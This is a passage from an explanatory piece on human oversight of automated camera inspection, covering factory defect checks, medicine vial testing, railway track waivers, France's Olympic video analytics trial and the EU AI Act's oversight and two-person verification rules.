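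Regulators can at least stop companies from claiming more than they can prove. In 2022, a student in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through a school entrance scanner made by Evolv, and later stabbed a classmate. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, investigated the company's advertising. A 2024 settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about its products and required it to let schools cancel their contracts. Entrance scanners work differently from gun-detecting cameras, but a school choosing between them needs the same kind of proof for both.

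### Eight kinds of alert in France

France took the unusual step of writing an independent evaluation into the law that allowed its trial. An act of May 2023, passed in preparation for the 2024 Olympic Games in Paris, let the authorities use software to analyse video from large sporting and cultural events. It banned facial recognition, and the government limited the software to eight kinds of event:

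- an abandoned object
- a weapon
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden area
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a sudden crowd movement
- a crowd that is too dense
- a fire

The software could only draw an operator's attention to one of these. An alert could not be the sole basis for a decision about an individual or for a prosecution, so a person had to look at the video and decide whether to send anyone. Gun-detection alerts have a broader role in American schools, where a confirmed picture can bring armed police within minutes.

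The evaluation committee, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, reported in January 2025 that the software's results varied widely with the kind of event and the place. The software did best at detecting people in forbidden areas and movement in the wrong direction. Its estimates of crowd density were less consistent, and it did poorly with abandoned objects, falls and fires.

An operator can draw a forbidden area on the screen, and the software then only has to detect whether somebody is inside it. Detecting an abandoned suitcase is harder, because it looks the same as one whose owner has walked a few steps away to read a timetable. The software has to work out who owns the case and whether they are coming back, which a human operator may also struggle to do.

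The trial ended in March 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it, but in April the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the transport security bill that members had attached it to. The Council did not decide whether the technology was good enough to keep. A later bill, for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, included a provision to revive the trial until the end of 2027.

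## How much do factories and infrastructure inspectors let the machine decide?

Factories have let cameras reject products without human approval for decades, though few people would let a camera send armed police to a school without anyone looking at the picture. If a picture on a bottling line shows a bottle with no cap, the system can trigger a jet of air that blows the bottle off the belt. Manufacturers used such systems long before neural networks, because a few fixed rules about size, shape and brightness are enough to recognise a missing cap.

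Factories hand inspection to machines partly because production lines move so fast. *Automated Visual Inspection* (Klein, 2026) describes a line that makes asphalt roofing shingles at up to 850 feet a minute. That is more than four metres a second, so an inspector beside the belt would have about half a second to look at each two-metre stretch. Checking every product by hand also takes many staff, and their results vary, according to *AI-Powered Automation for Quality Control Processes* from the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA.

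A factory also controls what the camera films. Engineers can keep the lighting, distance and angle constant, and they know which product is on the belt, whereas a street camera films in any weather and records any passer-by. Most factory errors cost money rather than hurting anyone. A bottling plant that wrongly rejects one bottle in a thousand loses some drink, and can work out whether a better camera would save more than it costs.

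### Rechecking what the machine rejects

Many factories let the software reject parts and have a person recheck only the rejects. Of the 100,000 circuit boards in the first example, the software rejected 900 faulty boards and 990 good ones, and passed 100 faulty ones. An inspector would recheck the 1,890 rejected boards and put the ones that look good back on the belt.

The table compares three versions of this line. In the last, the inspector misjudges 5% of the good boards and 5% of the faulty ones. As before, an escape costs €200, a scrapped good board €5 and a recheck €0.50.

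| Per 100,000 boards | No recheck | Perfect recheck | Recheck with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good boards scrapped | 990 | 0 | 50 |
| Faulty boards sent to customers | 100 | 100 | 145 |
| Total cost | €24,950 | €20,945 | €30,195 |

Even a perfect inspector finds none of the 100 escapes, because those boards never reach the recheck station. The fallible inspector adds 45 more escapes by putting faulty boards back on the belt. The factory would have done better to scrap every reject. At these prices, the recheck saves money only if the inspector wrongly clears fewer than about 2% of the faulty boards. Rechecking would make more sense for an expensive part whose faults do little harm, such as a car door with a possible paint blemish.

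Rechecking can also mislead the engineers who maintain the system. The corrections they get from the recheck station cover only good boards that the software rejected, not faulty boards that it passed. If they use only these corrections to retrain the model or adjust the threshold, they will only have reasons to make the system more lenient. Escapes could then rise even as results at the recheck station steadily improved.

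To find defects that inspection missed, somebody has to examine boards that passed, through audits, later tests or customer returns. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) draws on two years of work with manufacturers and technology suppliers in fields such as cars, aerospace and coatings. It notes that quality problems often emerge later in production or after it, and that inspection systems need feedback from those stages.

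A factory can also have people check any part the machine is unsure about, whether it leans toward accepting or rejecting it. This can catch some of the defective parts that are missed when people recheck only rejects. Sanjaya, Ahsan and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation of defect inspection performance through human-robot collaboration*, tested this with a robot arm that photographs metal cases for computer drives. If the robot is not confident about a case, a person accepts it by returning it to its slot or rejects it by removing it. The robot alone handled more than 1,600 cases an hour, and the robot and person together handled over 900 in conditions that often required the person.

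### Could the line run without inspectors?

The practical case for full autonomy is that inspection is tiring and repetitive. Klein, whose company Zetamotion supplies inspection software, accepts that attention drops when people examine thousands of parts under time pressure. He considers automation straightforward for simple checks, such as whether a hole is present or a barcode is readable.

Automated inspection is much harder when the product varies. Asphalt shingles are meant to look uneven, so an oddly textured patch may be normal, while a similar patch where granules have come off is a defect. In Vision Systems Design's *On Vision* (2023), Zohar Kantor of the inspection company Lean.AI makes a similar point about faint scratches on ground metal and "permissible defects", which are visible but acceptable. Kantor thinks a system that learns from about 50 pictures of good parts might work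 for simple products, but not for these.

People often disagree about cosmetic flaws in particular. According to Klein, inspectors, shifts and suppliers can all have different standards for what is acceptable. If two inspectors disagree about 10% of scratched parts, no software can agree with both of them about those parts, so its average agreement with the pair can't exceed 95%. A better camera would not raise that limit, so the factory first has to decide what counts as an unacceptable scratch. Klein suggests doing this with agreed rules and sessions in which inspectors compare their judgments.

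The line keeps changing even after everybody agrees. A new supplier's metal may be shinier, or a customer may start to accept small marks. Klein warns factories against installing a system and forgetting it, and recommends a trial in which nobody acts on the software's decisions. If people inspect every part during the trial, the factory can compare their decisions with the software's and find both false rejects and escapes, which a recheck station can't do.

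Suppliers' published results need careful reading. Klein reports that at Aviation Glass, which makes glass for aircraft interiors, inspection time fell from more than 20 minutes a panel to seconds, saving over 1,200 hours a year, and "detection accuracy" reached 99.99%. The time saved implies roughly 3,600 panels a year. If the accuracy figure applied to whole panels, there would be one wrong decision in 10,000, or about one every three years. To establish that rate, the factory would need to inspect some 30,000 panels without an error, which is eight years' production. The figure probably refers to something smaller than a panel, such as individual marks, and Klein does not separate misses from false rejects.

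Klein also reports that inspectors gave less feedback over time, and takes this as a sign that the system had learned what they knew. That may be right, but inspectors would also give less feedback if automation bias had led them to stop questioning the system's results.

Someone must also have the authority to change the threshold. A production manager whose bonus depends on output has a reason to make the system more lenient, while a quality manager who handles complaints has a reason to make it stricter. A supplier's engineer may be the only person who knows how to change the threshold. If nobody is clearly responsible for it, a threshold raised to get through a busy night shift could stay raised for months.

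### A three-tier scheme

In *Balancing Autonomy and Human Oversight in Manufacturing AI*, a Vision Systems Design podcast interview, Dijam Panigrahi proposes sorting tasks into three tiers: human in the loop, limited autonomy and full autonomy. Panigrahi co-founded GridRaster, which sells AI for manufacturing and defence. He says most of its customers prefer the first tier, in which software might do 80% of the work but a person makes the key decisions. He sees full autonomy mainly in office tasks such as recording data.

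Panigrahi would let a vision system decide alone whether an aircraft cabin seat is torn, because a mistake would only leave a passenger dissatisfied. He would keep a person in the loop when checking for missing rivets and bolts, since software might find about 99.9% of them but never all.

The distinction is sensible, but the stated reason for it is incomplete. No inspector finds every missing rivet either, so a human check adds safety only if the person finds some that the software missed. An engineer who looks only where the software has marked a problem won't find those.

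"Limited autonomy" is also vague, because it could describe a system that acts while somebody watches, or one that decides easy cases and passes the rest to a person.

Panigrahi says people are already a bottleneck because they can't keep up with the software, and expects some tasks to need no human review once there is enough evidence. That evidence has to include checks of parts the machine passed, because checking only the parts it flagged can't show which defects it missed.

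### Aircraft: assistance and a signature

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has its own scale for AI. At level 1, the system assists a person, at level 2 it works with one as part of a team, and at level 3 it largely decides and acts itself. Level 1A systems help a person acquire and analyse information, and level 1B systems help them choose what to do, so the scale follows the stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described.

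EASA's 2024 guidance covered only levels 1 and 2. Its examples include software that looks for damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images of aircraft parts. Software that marks a possible crack for an engineer to assess would be at level 1. If it also scheduled the repair without the engineer's approval, it would be at a higher level and require stronger evidence.

Panigrahi describes similar limits in practice. In his example, software photographs damage on a wing, measures and locates it, and suggests its type. A person then verifies the result before a robot starts a repair. The first two stages can be almost fully automatic because the person still decides whether the repair starts.

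European law also requires authorised staff to sign a certificate before an aircraft returns to service after maintenance. This makes somebody legally responsible, but the signer relies on inspections done by others. The signature is therefore only as good a check on the software as those inspections are. If engineers examine only the areas that the software marked, an aircraft can be certified with a crack that the software missed.

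### Vials: as good as a person

Manufacturers of injectable medicines inspect each filled vial for glass fragments, fibres, cracks and similar faults, often by machine. EU rules on sterile medicines allow machine inspection if the manufacturer shows that the machine finds known defects at least as well as people do. Staff must also test the machine with defective samples before production starts and at regular intervals during each batch.

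Companies often compare machines with human inspectors using the Knapp test, which Julius Knapp and colleagues developed around 1980. Several inspectors examine the same set of vials many times without knowing which are defective, and staff record how often each vial is rejected. Vials that the inspectors reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone". The machine then inspects the same vials repeatedly, and its average rejection rate in that zone must match or exceed the inspectors' average.

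| Vial in the reject zone | Inspectors reject it | Machine rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 100% |
| D | 70% | 45% |
| Average | 85% | 86% |

The machine passes, although it is much worse than people at finding the fault in vial D. If D contains a glass fragment and the others have harmless scratches on the outside, replacing the inspectors would make the product less safe. A fibre that people notice only half the time would fall outside the reject zone, so finding or missing it would not affect the machine's score. Because human judgments define the zone, the comparison can't reveal a hairline crack that nobody can see. Detecting one requires a different kind of test, such as a leak test.

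The EU is preparing additional rules for AI. In 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international organisation of medicines inspectorates, consulted on a draft, which PIC/S published as *Annex 22*. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, reports that it had drawn about 1,300 comments and was still a draft in early November 2026. The rules would apply to AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data reliability. The software company Scilife gives the example of a vision system that accepts or rejects tablets.

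Under the draft, a model for such a critical use must not keep learning during production and must always give the same output for the same input. The draft excludes generative AI from critical uses. That could change, since the European Medicines Agency held a workshop in mid-2026 to collect evidence on the subject (*Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop*).

The draft keeps the principle that a machine must be at least as good as the process it replaces, so a manufacturer has to measure its inspectors' performance first. It must also use enough test samples, including enough for each separate group, such as a type of defect, where relevant, which would help to expose the problem with vial D. Suppose that inspectors find 80% of cracked vials and the machine finds 27 out of 30, or 90%. The machine's true rate could plausibly be as low as 76%. If it found 90 out of 100, the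 manufacturer could be reasonably confident that its true rate was above 80%.

The draft has no general requirement that a person approve every vial. Human review matters most where the manufacturer has tested the model less thoroughly and relies on an operator to make the decision. The manufacturer must then define the operator's responsibilities, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual inspection. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to check every output.

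Bhandari calls this a trade, in which a company can test the model less if it controls the human reviewer more. He thinks most companies find it harder to control the reviewer, because they have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. The trade requires more than adding a human in the loop. At the Siemens factory, for instance, a manufacturer would have had to notice that workers who saw only the score did worse than the model.

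Even a consistent reviewer can miss some errors. Bhandari advised a medicines company whose AI tool read incident reports and proposed a severity rating for each incident. Quality staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. After a few months, a review showed that the tool had never rated an incident at one site as high-risk. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, and its reports lacked the words the tool relied on.

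The tool worked with text, but a vision model could fail in the same way if a new supplier's glass made small cracks look fainter. Each passed vial would look fine to a reviewer, and the problem would show only as a fall in the number of vials rejected for cracks. The draft therefore requires regular monitoring of both the model's performance and its input. Staff must also document any change to the model, the system or the objects it inspects, and decide whether to test again.

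These provisions largely settle who controls the threshold. An expert in the production process must define the performance targets before testing begins, and a shift manager could not quietly change the system afterwards. For very uncertain cases, the draft suggests considering an "undecided" result, which a manufacturer could then send to a person.

### Railway track: fewer human inspections

On American railways, the dispute is over how often people should still inspect the track themselves. Federal rules require visual inspections twice a week on most main lines and once a week on some slower, lightly used ones. The automated alternative is a *track geometry measurement system*, which uses lasers, cameras and other sensors on a train to measure things like the distance between the rails and their alignment. FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* notes that these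 measurements show the track under the weight of a loaded train, which an inspector on foot can't see.

Railroads began official trials in 2018. BNSF, one of the largest, got permission in 2021 to keep using the system with fewer visual inspections. But the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail safety regulator, refused to let it expand the programme. A federal appeals court overturned that refusal, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2023). An advisory group met 11 times to seek a compromise but gave up in March 2024.

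In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads asked for a national waiver to reduce visual inspections from twice a week to twice a month on lines that a measuring train checked every month. The association argued that railroads would find defects earlier, expose fewer inspectors to injury and work more efficiently, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Notice of Petition for Waiver of Compliance* (2025).

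Trains reports the association's figures: what it calls the defect ratio fell from 3.08 to 0.24 on track in the trials, and at BNSF the machines found 200 geometry defects for every one that people found. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* reports that, over two years at BNSF, manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, while automated measurement with fewer manual inspections found 4.54.

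These figures are good evidence that machines are much better at measuring geometry, but weak evidence that railroads can safely reduce visual inspections, because people also look for defects that the machines don't measure. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) adds that several railroads never reduced visual inspections below the legal minimum during their trials. Any improvement on those lines came from adding a machine, so it doesn't show what happens when people inspect less.

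The unions that represent track inspectors wanted railroads to use automated inspection more often and keep every human inspection. According to the Transportation Trades Department (2025), a group of transport unions, the automated systems can't identify 17 regulated types of defect, including problems with the stones under the track, gaps between rails and faulty switch components.

The unions' figures can also mislead. In Transportation Trades Department's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), geometry accounts for 6 of the 23 types of defect that inspectors must look for, or 26%. A union publication quoted in Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) gives 26% as the share of all track-related defects. These are different measures, because some types of defect are much more common than others. Neither percentage shows what share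 of derailments the machines could prevent.

A simple calculation shows what railroads gain and lose by exchanging one kind of inspection for the other. If inspections are *T* days apart and each finds a given defect with probability *d*, the average wait from the defect's appearance to its discovery is

*T*(1/*d* − 1/2) days.

Suppose that an inspector notices a dangerous gap between rails 80% of the time but a slight geometry fault only 1% of the time. The measuring train finds 95% of the geometry faults and none of the gaps. (These rates are invented.)

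| Inspection | Gap between rails | Slight geometry fault |
|---|---|---|
| By eye, twice a week | 2.6 days | 11 months |
| By eye, once a week | 5.3 days | 23 months |
| By eye, twice a month | 11 days | 4 years |
| Measuring train, once a month | Never | 17 days |

Adding the train cuts the time it takes to find a geometry fault from months to days, however often people inspect. Reducing visual inspections to twice a month would leave a gap undiscovered for almost nine days longer. Whether that delay matters depends on how quickly a gap becomes dangerous, which can't be inferred from the railroads' figures for geometry defects.

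Railroads argue that fewer routine patrols let inspectors spend more time on switches and other equipment the machines can't check. Norfolk Southern reported improvements in areas beyond the automated system's reach during an 18-month trial, according to Railway Supply's *Automated railroad track inspections reshape safety rules*. If the result holds up elsewhere, it would be the best argument for reducing patrols, because it concerns the defects that only people find.

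### The regulator's compromise

The FRA granted a five-year waiver in December 2025, but reduced visual inspections only to once a week. The main conditions are these.

- A measuring train must cover the main track and sidings at least monthly.
- A trained person must review the data, and staff must verify each defect at the track.
- A railroad must act on severe defects as soon as that person has validated them, and on all others within 24 hours.
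- Geometry defects must not exceed 2.0 per 100 miles tested, and severe ones 0.1 per 100 miles.
- If either figure is too high, visual inspections go back to twice a week, or whatever the normal rule requires, until it comes down.

The regulator rejected the association's requests for up to 72 hours to deal with a defect and for two months above the limits before full inspections resumed. The timetable still has a gap, because the 24 hours start only after somebody has reviewed the data, and the waiver requires only that the review be prompt. An inspector who finds the same defect on foot can restrict trains at once.

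Like the recheck station in a factory, the two human checks on the data can dismiss a false alert but can't find a defect that the measuring train missed. The weekly visual inspection looks for other defects. The regulator can run its own measuring vehicles over the same track, which could reveal defects that the railroad's system missed.

The limits count only geometry defects, so a line with straight, well-spaced rails on rotting wooden ties could keep its reduced inspections even though it needed more. Derailments and the regulator's own inspections can reveal such a problem, but later than is desirable.

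A railroad also proposes how to group its lines for calculating defect rates. Suppose a 100-mile branch has 12 geometry defects and 900 miles of better track have 6. The branch alone would fail badly, but together they have 1.8 defects per 100 miles and pass. A small railroad, however, can fail because of one severe defect, which puts any group of less than 1,000 miles over the limit. The regulator tells railroads to consider similarities in traffic and operation when they form groups, which should prevent the most obvious abuses.

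The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) presents the technology as a complement to visual inspection, although the waiver lets railroads halve the usual number of inspections. The unions still oppose any reduction, but they regard the new waiver's conditions as a minimum. In the Transportation Trades Department's *TTD Urges FRA To Deny BNSF Request to Waive Track Inspection Requirements* (2025), they urge the regulator to end BNSF's older, separate waiver, partly because the public can see little or no data from it, whereas the regulator publishes the monthly results under the national waiver.

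People could easily misread those results. Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect on track near Altoona, Pennsylvania, on 2 August 2026, and trains derailed there on 11 August and 23 October. These derailments are not evidence against replacing inspectors, because the railroad told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced human inspections in the region, and two other trains had already derailed there earlier in the year. A year without derailments on the line next year would be evidence in favour only if the railroad had actually reduced human inspections.

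### What happens after an escape

The four kinds of inspection differ most in what follows when a defect gets through.

| | Possible result of an escape | Later chances to find the defect | Main purpose of human inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | A product that doesn't work | Electrical tests and customer returns | To recover good boards |
| Vial | Harm to a patient | Sample checks before sale, then very few | To set the standard for the machine |
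| Railway track | A derailment | The next inspection, within days or weeks | To find other kinds of defect |
| Aircraft | An accident | Later scheduled inspections | To judge damage and take responsibility |

A vial normally gets one full inspection before somebody injects the contents, so a manufacturer needs strong evidence about how often the machine misses defects before relying on it. Many manufacturers also have people inspect a random sample of the vials that passed, to check whether defective ones got through. Railway track and aircraft, by contrast, get repeated inspections. Aircraft engineers plan for misses by setting the intervals so that inspectors have more than one chance to find a growing crack before it becomes dangerous.

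Human inspection adds most where it provides information that machines don't, and the weekly track inspection is the clearest example. To replace it, a railroad would need a system that also detects faulty switches and rotten ties, not just one that measures track geometry more accurately. The FRA also invites railroads to submit data from cameras and ground-penetrating radar, so there may be fewer defects that only people can find.

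Legal habit also plays some part, although it is hard to separate from caution. The FRA chose one visual inspection a week mainly because that was the most common frequency in the trials, and nobody had shown it to be the best. It will consider a further reduction after the first year. To decide well, it will need to compare lines where people inspect once a week with similar lines where they still inspect twice, and count the defects that the measuring trains can't find.

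## What does European law require of the human overseer?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is much broader than the American regulators' decision on how often people must inspect one kind of railway track. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of every AI system classed as *high-risk*, including some that recognise faces and some that sort job applications.

The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. If a software company sells facial recognition to a football stadium that wants to keep out people it has banned, the company is the provider, the stadium is the deployer, and the overseer is an operator in the stadium's control room. Article 14 requires the company to supply a system that she can oversee, and Article 26 requires the stadium to enable her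 to do so, but neither article makes her personally liable.

### From the supplier to the control room

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and setting. A provider can build a measure into the product, such as a screen that shows both photographs at full size, or specify one for the deployer to arrange, such as a limit on how many cameras one operator covers. The provider must also plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a stadium lowering the threshold before a big match or loading a blurred photograph onto its watchlist.

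The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The stadium must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must make sure that any input data it controls, which would include the watchlist photographs, suit the system's purpose. It must monitor the system and keep the logs for at least six months. If the stadium has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

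Article 14 lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column shows what each could mean for the stadium's operator.

| The overseer must be able to | In the control room |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | She knows how often past alerts were wrong and which camera faces the evening sun, and she reports a sudden rise in alerts |
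| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that an alert can sway her own view of two faces |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of a match |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can dismiss an alert, or call back a steward who is already on the way |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can switch off the alerts without asking anyone, and knows who will watch the gates instead |

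The duty on automation bias is the weakest of these because it requires operators only to be aware of the bias, not to resist it. In the earlier face-matching experiments, the machine's answer swayed even careful volunteers, so an operator could pass a written test on automation bias and still accept a false match.

### Two people for every match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for *remote biometric identification*, finding out who somebody is by comparing their face or another bodily feature with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. At the stadium, a steward could not turn a man away until both the operator and a colleague had separately checked and confirmed that he was on the list.

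The rule covers live cameras and retrospective searches, but not a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller matches their passport photograph.

"Separately" is open to interpretation. The Act's introductory recitals allow one of the two people to be the system's operator, and suggest that it could be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. The article does not prevent the second person from seeing the first one's answer, though the earlier experiments suggest that the success of double review depends heavily on whether they see it. A stadium that wanted the checks to be truly separate would therefore hide the first answer until the second person had decided.

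EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. The waiver has to be set in law, so a police chief can't decide on it alone, but a national parliament could lift the requirement for every force in the country.

A second check would probably add little work. London's police, who are outside the EU, had 2,077 live alerts in a year. If a second officer had spent 30 seconds on each one, the checks would have taken about 17 hours in total. Delay is a better argument than workload for calling a second check disproportionate, since a wanted person may walk away while the second officer is looking. Retrospective searches are usually less urgent. At 30 seconds each, a second check of 300,000 searches a year would take 2,500 hours, which is less than two full-time jobs for a whole country, although long lists of similar faces would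 take more time.

The exception matters because it covers the uses that people dispute most. A wrong match by the police or at a border can lead to detention, whereas one at a stadium may only make someone miss a game. The rule is firmest for private companies, although they can do less to the people they flag. Even where a country lifts the rule, the rest of Article 14 still applies.

### Which cameras are high-risk?

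The class depends mainly on what a system is for. This table sorts the vision systems in the earlier sections, with some close relatives.

| Vision system | Position under the AI Act | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Prohibited except for three purposes; high-risk when lawful | Ban: 2 February 2025; high-risk duties: 2 December 2027 |
| Retrospective face search, or a company's watchlist camera | High-risk biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
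| Camera that serves as a safety component of a road, gas, water or power network | High-risk infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Camera that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger | High-risk if the lift requires outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that stops a factory press when a hand comes near | Separate rules under machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Camera that looks for scratches on finished goods | Normally not high-risk | None under Article 14 |

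Article 5 contains the ban in the first row. Police may use live recognition in public places only to search for particular victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must also permit it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an urgent case, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. A broad watchlist like London's, which can include people under a court order whom the police only want to check on, would be hard to fit within these limits.

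Retrospective searches face looser limits. Police who search for a particular suspect or convicted person must get approval in advance or within 48 hours. But Article 26 waives this requirement for the first identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. That exception seems to cover the most common search, in which an investigator has a picture of an unknown thief and wants a name. Police must document every search, and they may not rely on the match alone to take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. An arrest would count, but it is less clear whether a short conversation in the street would.

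Surprisingly, a camera system that looks for guns probably falls outside the high-risk class, because it doesn't identify anybody and spotting a weapon is not among the listed police or school uses. If the Kenwood High School incident had happened in France or Germany, Article 14 would probably not have covered the alert that led to it.

Most factory inspection also falls outside the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrows the meaning of *safety component*. A component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The regulation's recitals exclude systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or the "non-safety related aspects" of quality control. A camera that checks paintwork could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if another camera on the same machine has a safety function because it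 protects the worker's hands.

A camera that checks for missing brake bolts is harder to classify. It is not part of the car, but if it fails, somebody could die. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, so the classification depends largely on whether the camera counts as a component of a product that the Act lists. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the Commission's draft guidance distinguishes safety functions from quality control, but that distinction doesn't settle cases where a quality check is also a safety check. The guidance is not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For aircraft, vials and railway track, the sector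 rules described earlier matter more.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't take an AI system out of the high-risk class. According to the Commission's draft, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), human involvement "has no effect" on classification. For example, a police search tool has the same purpose whether an officer checks every match or none.

### What applies now

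The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start for biometric systems in August 2026, but the amendments moved the date to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities.

The prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since February 2025, so police can already break the law by scanning a crowd for shoplifters. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Act's transparency duties began on 2 August 2026. For cameras, this mainly means that anyone using software to read people's emotions or sort them into categories must generally inform the people in view.

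Organisations must also take measures to develop their staff's understanding of AI. The amendments softened this duty, which no longer requires a sufficient level of knowledge. The stadium could meet it today by putting its operator through a course, even if the operator failed. From December 2027, Article 26 will require the person overseeing the system to be competent.

If a supplier lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date, the high-risk duties don't apply to that model, including units sold later, unless its design changes significantly. The stadium could therefore buy an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 and never have to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, so the police could use a non-compliant older face-search system for more than two and a half years after the duties take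 effect.

This arrangement means buyers don't have to replace working equipment. It could also discourage useful changes, since a supplier that redesigned its software to reduce errors might bring an exempt product under the full rules.

### When a human step is only nominal

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already governs some decisions made about people from camera images. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with tighter limits for biometric data. The article is irrelevant to most industrial inspection, which assesses products rather than people.

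If one human click takes a decision outside Article 22, the word "solely" gives companies an incentive to add that click whether or not it is useful. The AI Act's classification avoids this incentive. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) suspect in *Humanwashing* that most AI systems will escape the rule this way, and that the public will learn little about what the people involved in them do.

The EU's Court of Justice closed part of this gap in the SCHUFA case of 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts, and argued that the bank made the decision on each loan. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have argued that it made no decision, and the bank could have argued that a person made it.

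In the same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's removal of drivers from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that the staff's role in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

Neither case was about cameras, but the reasoning applies to them fairly well. If the stadium's stewards turn away everyone the software flags, and a supervisor confirms each match within a second, a court could well find that the software made the decision. That finding would be harder to reach if the supervisor regularly rejected matches and could explain why. Cornelia Kutterer, a researcher interviewed in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, likewise points out that the GDPR already calls for a "meaningful" level of human involvement.

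A directive separate from the GDPR covers police work on crime, and it also restricts solely automated decisions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation after the amendments to the AI Act had become law.

### How Spain's regulator reads the duty

AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, has published a non-binding guideline on Article 14. Its examples are an insulin pump and a system that awards social aid, but most of its advice would also suit a control room.

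AESIA generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems, even where there are many decisions to approve. It is wary of a human on the loop, which it defines more narrowly than this reference does, as somebody who corrects decisions afterwards. It reasons that some harm to people's rights is difficult to reverse. For example, a fan wrongly turned away from the stadium would miss the match, even if the stadium later apologised.

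Baum and Laux, by contrast, count only a person on the loop as an overseer. Article 14 partly supports both readings, since overriding and stopping a system are tasks for a person on the loop, while the two-person rule puts two people in the loop. A deployer could satisfy both readings by having two operators confirm each match and adding the separate reviewer whom Baum and Laux propose.

The guideline's most practical suggestion is a *forced error mode*, in which the system deliberately gives wrong answers to test whether staff notice. In the stadium example, the software would present a lookalike as a confirmed match. AESIA would use this mode before launch and in training, but never in live operation, where a deliberate error could lead to a real mistake.

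That caution has a drawback, because operators in a training room expect trick questions and will probably catch more of them than they would in the fourth hour of a quiet evening shift. A stadium could test operators during live operation, as airports do, if the software revealed the test as soon as they had answered and before it alerted any steward.

AESIA also recommends that the system record, for each case, what the software proposed or did and what the person finally did. It expects an immediate way to switch the system off, whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, and a plan for carrying on without it. For remote biometric identification, it expects a written procedure for the two separate checks.

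The guideline describes identification as a search through a comprehensive database and uses "recognition" for comparison with a limited, preselected group. This could mislead a stadium into concluding that its list of 300 banned fans is too short for the two-person rule to apply. Acting on that conclusion would be a considerable risk, because the Act's definition sets no minimum size for the database.

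### Who gets the blame?

Critics argue that naming an overseer can make things worse. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", to mean advertising a human in the loop to make a system look safe. They draw on Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies assume, without evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In Green's view, such policies let public bodies adopt flawed software and "shirk accountability" for the results.

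This could happen at the stadium. The software flags the wrong man, the operator confirms the match, and stewards throw him out. An inquiry finds that the operator had attended the training, knew about automation bias and had a button for dismissing alerts. The stadium disciplines her but leaves the threshold unchanged, and the next operator makes the same mistake.

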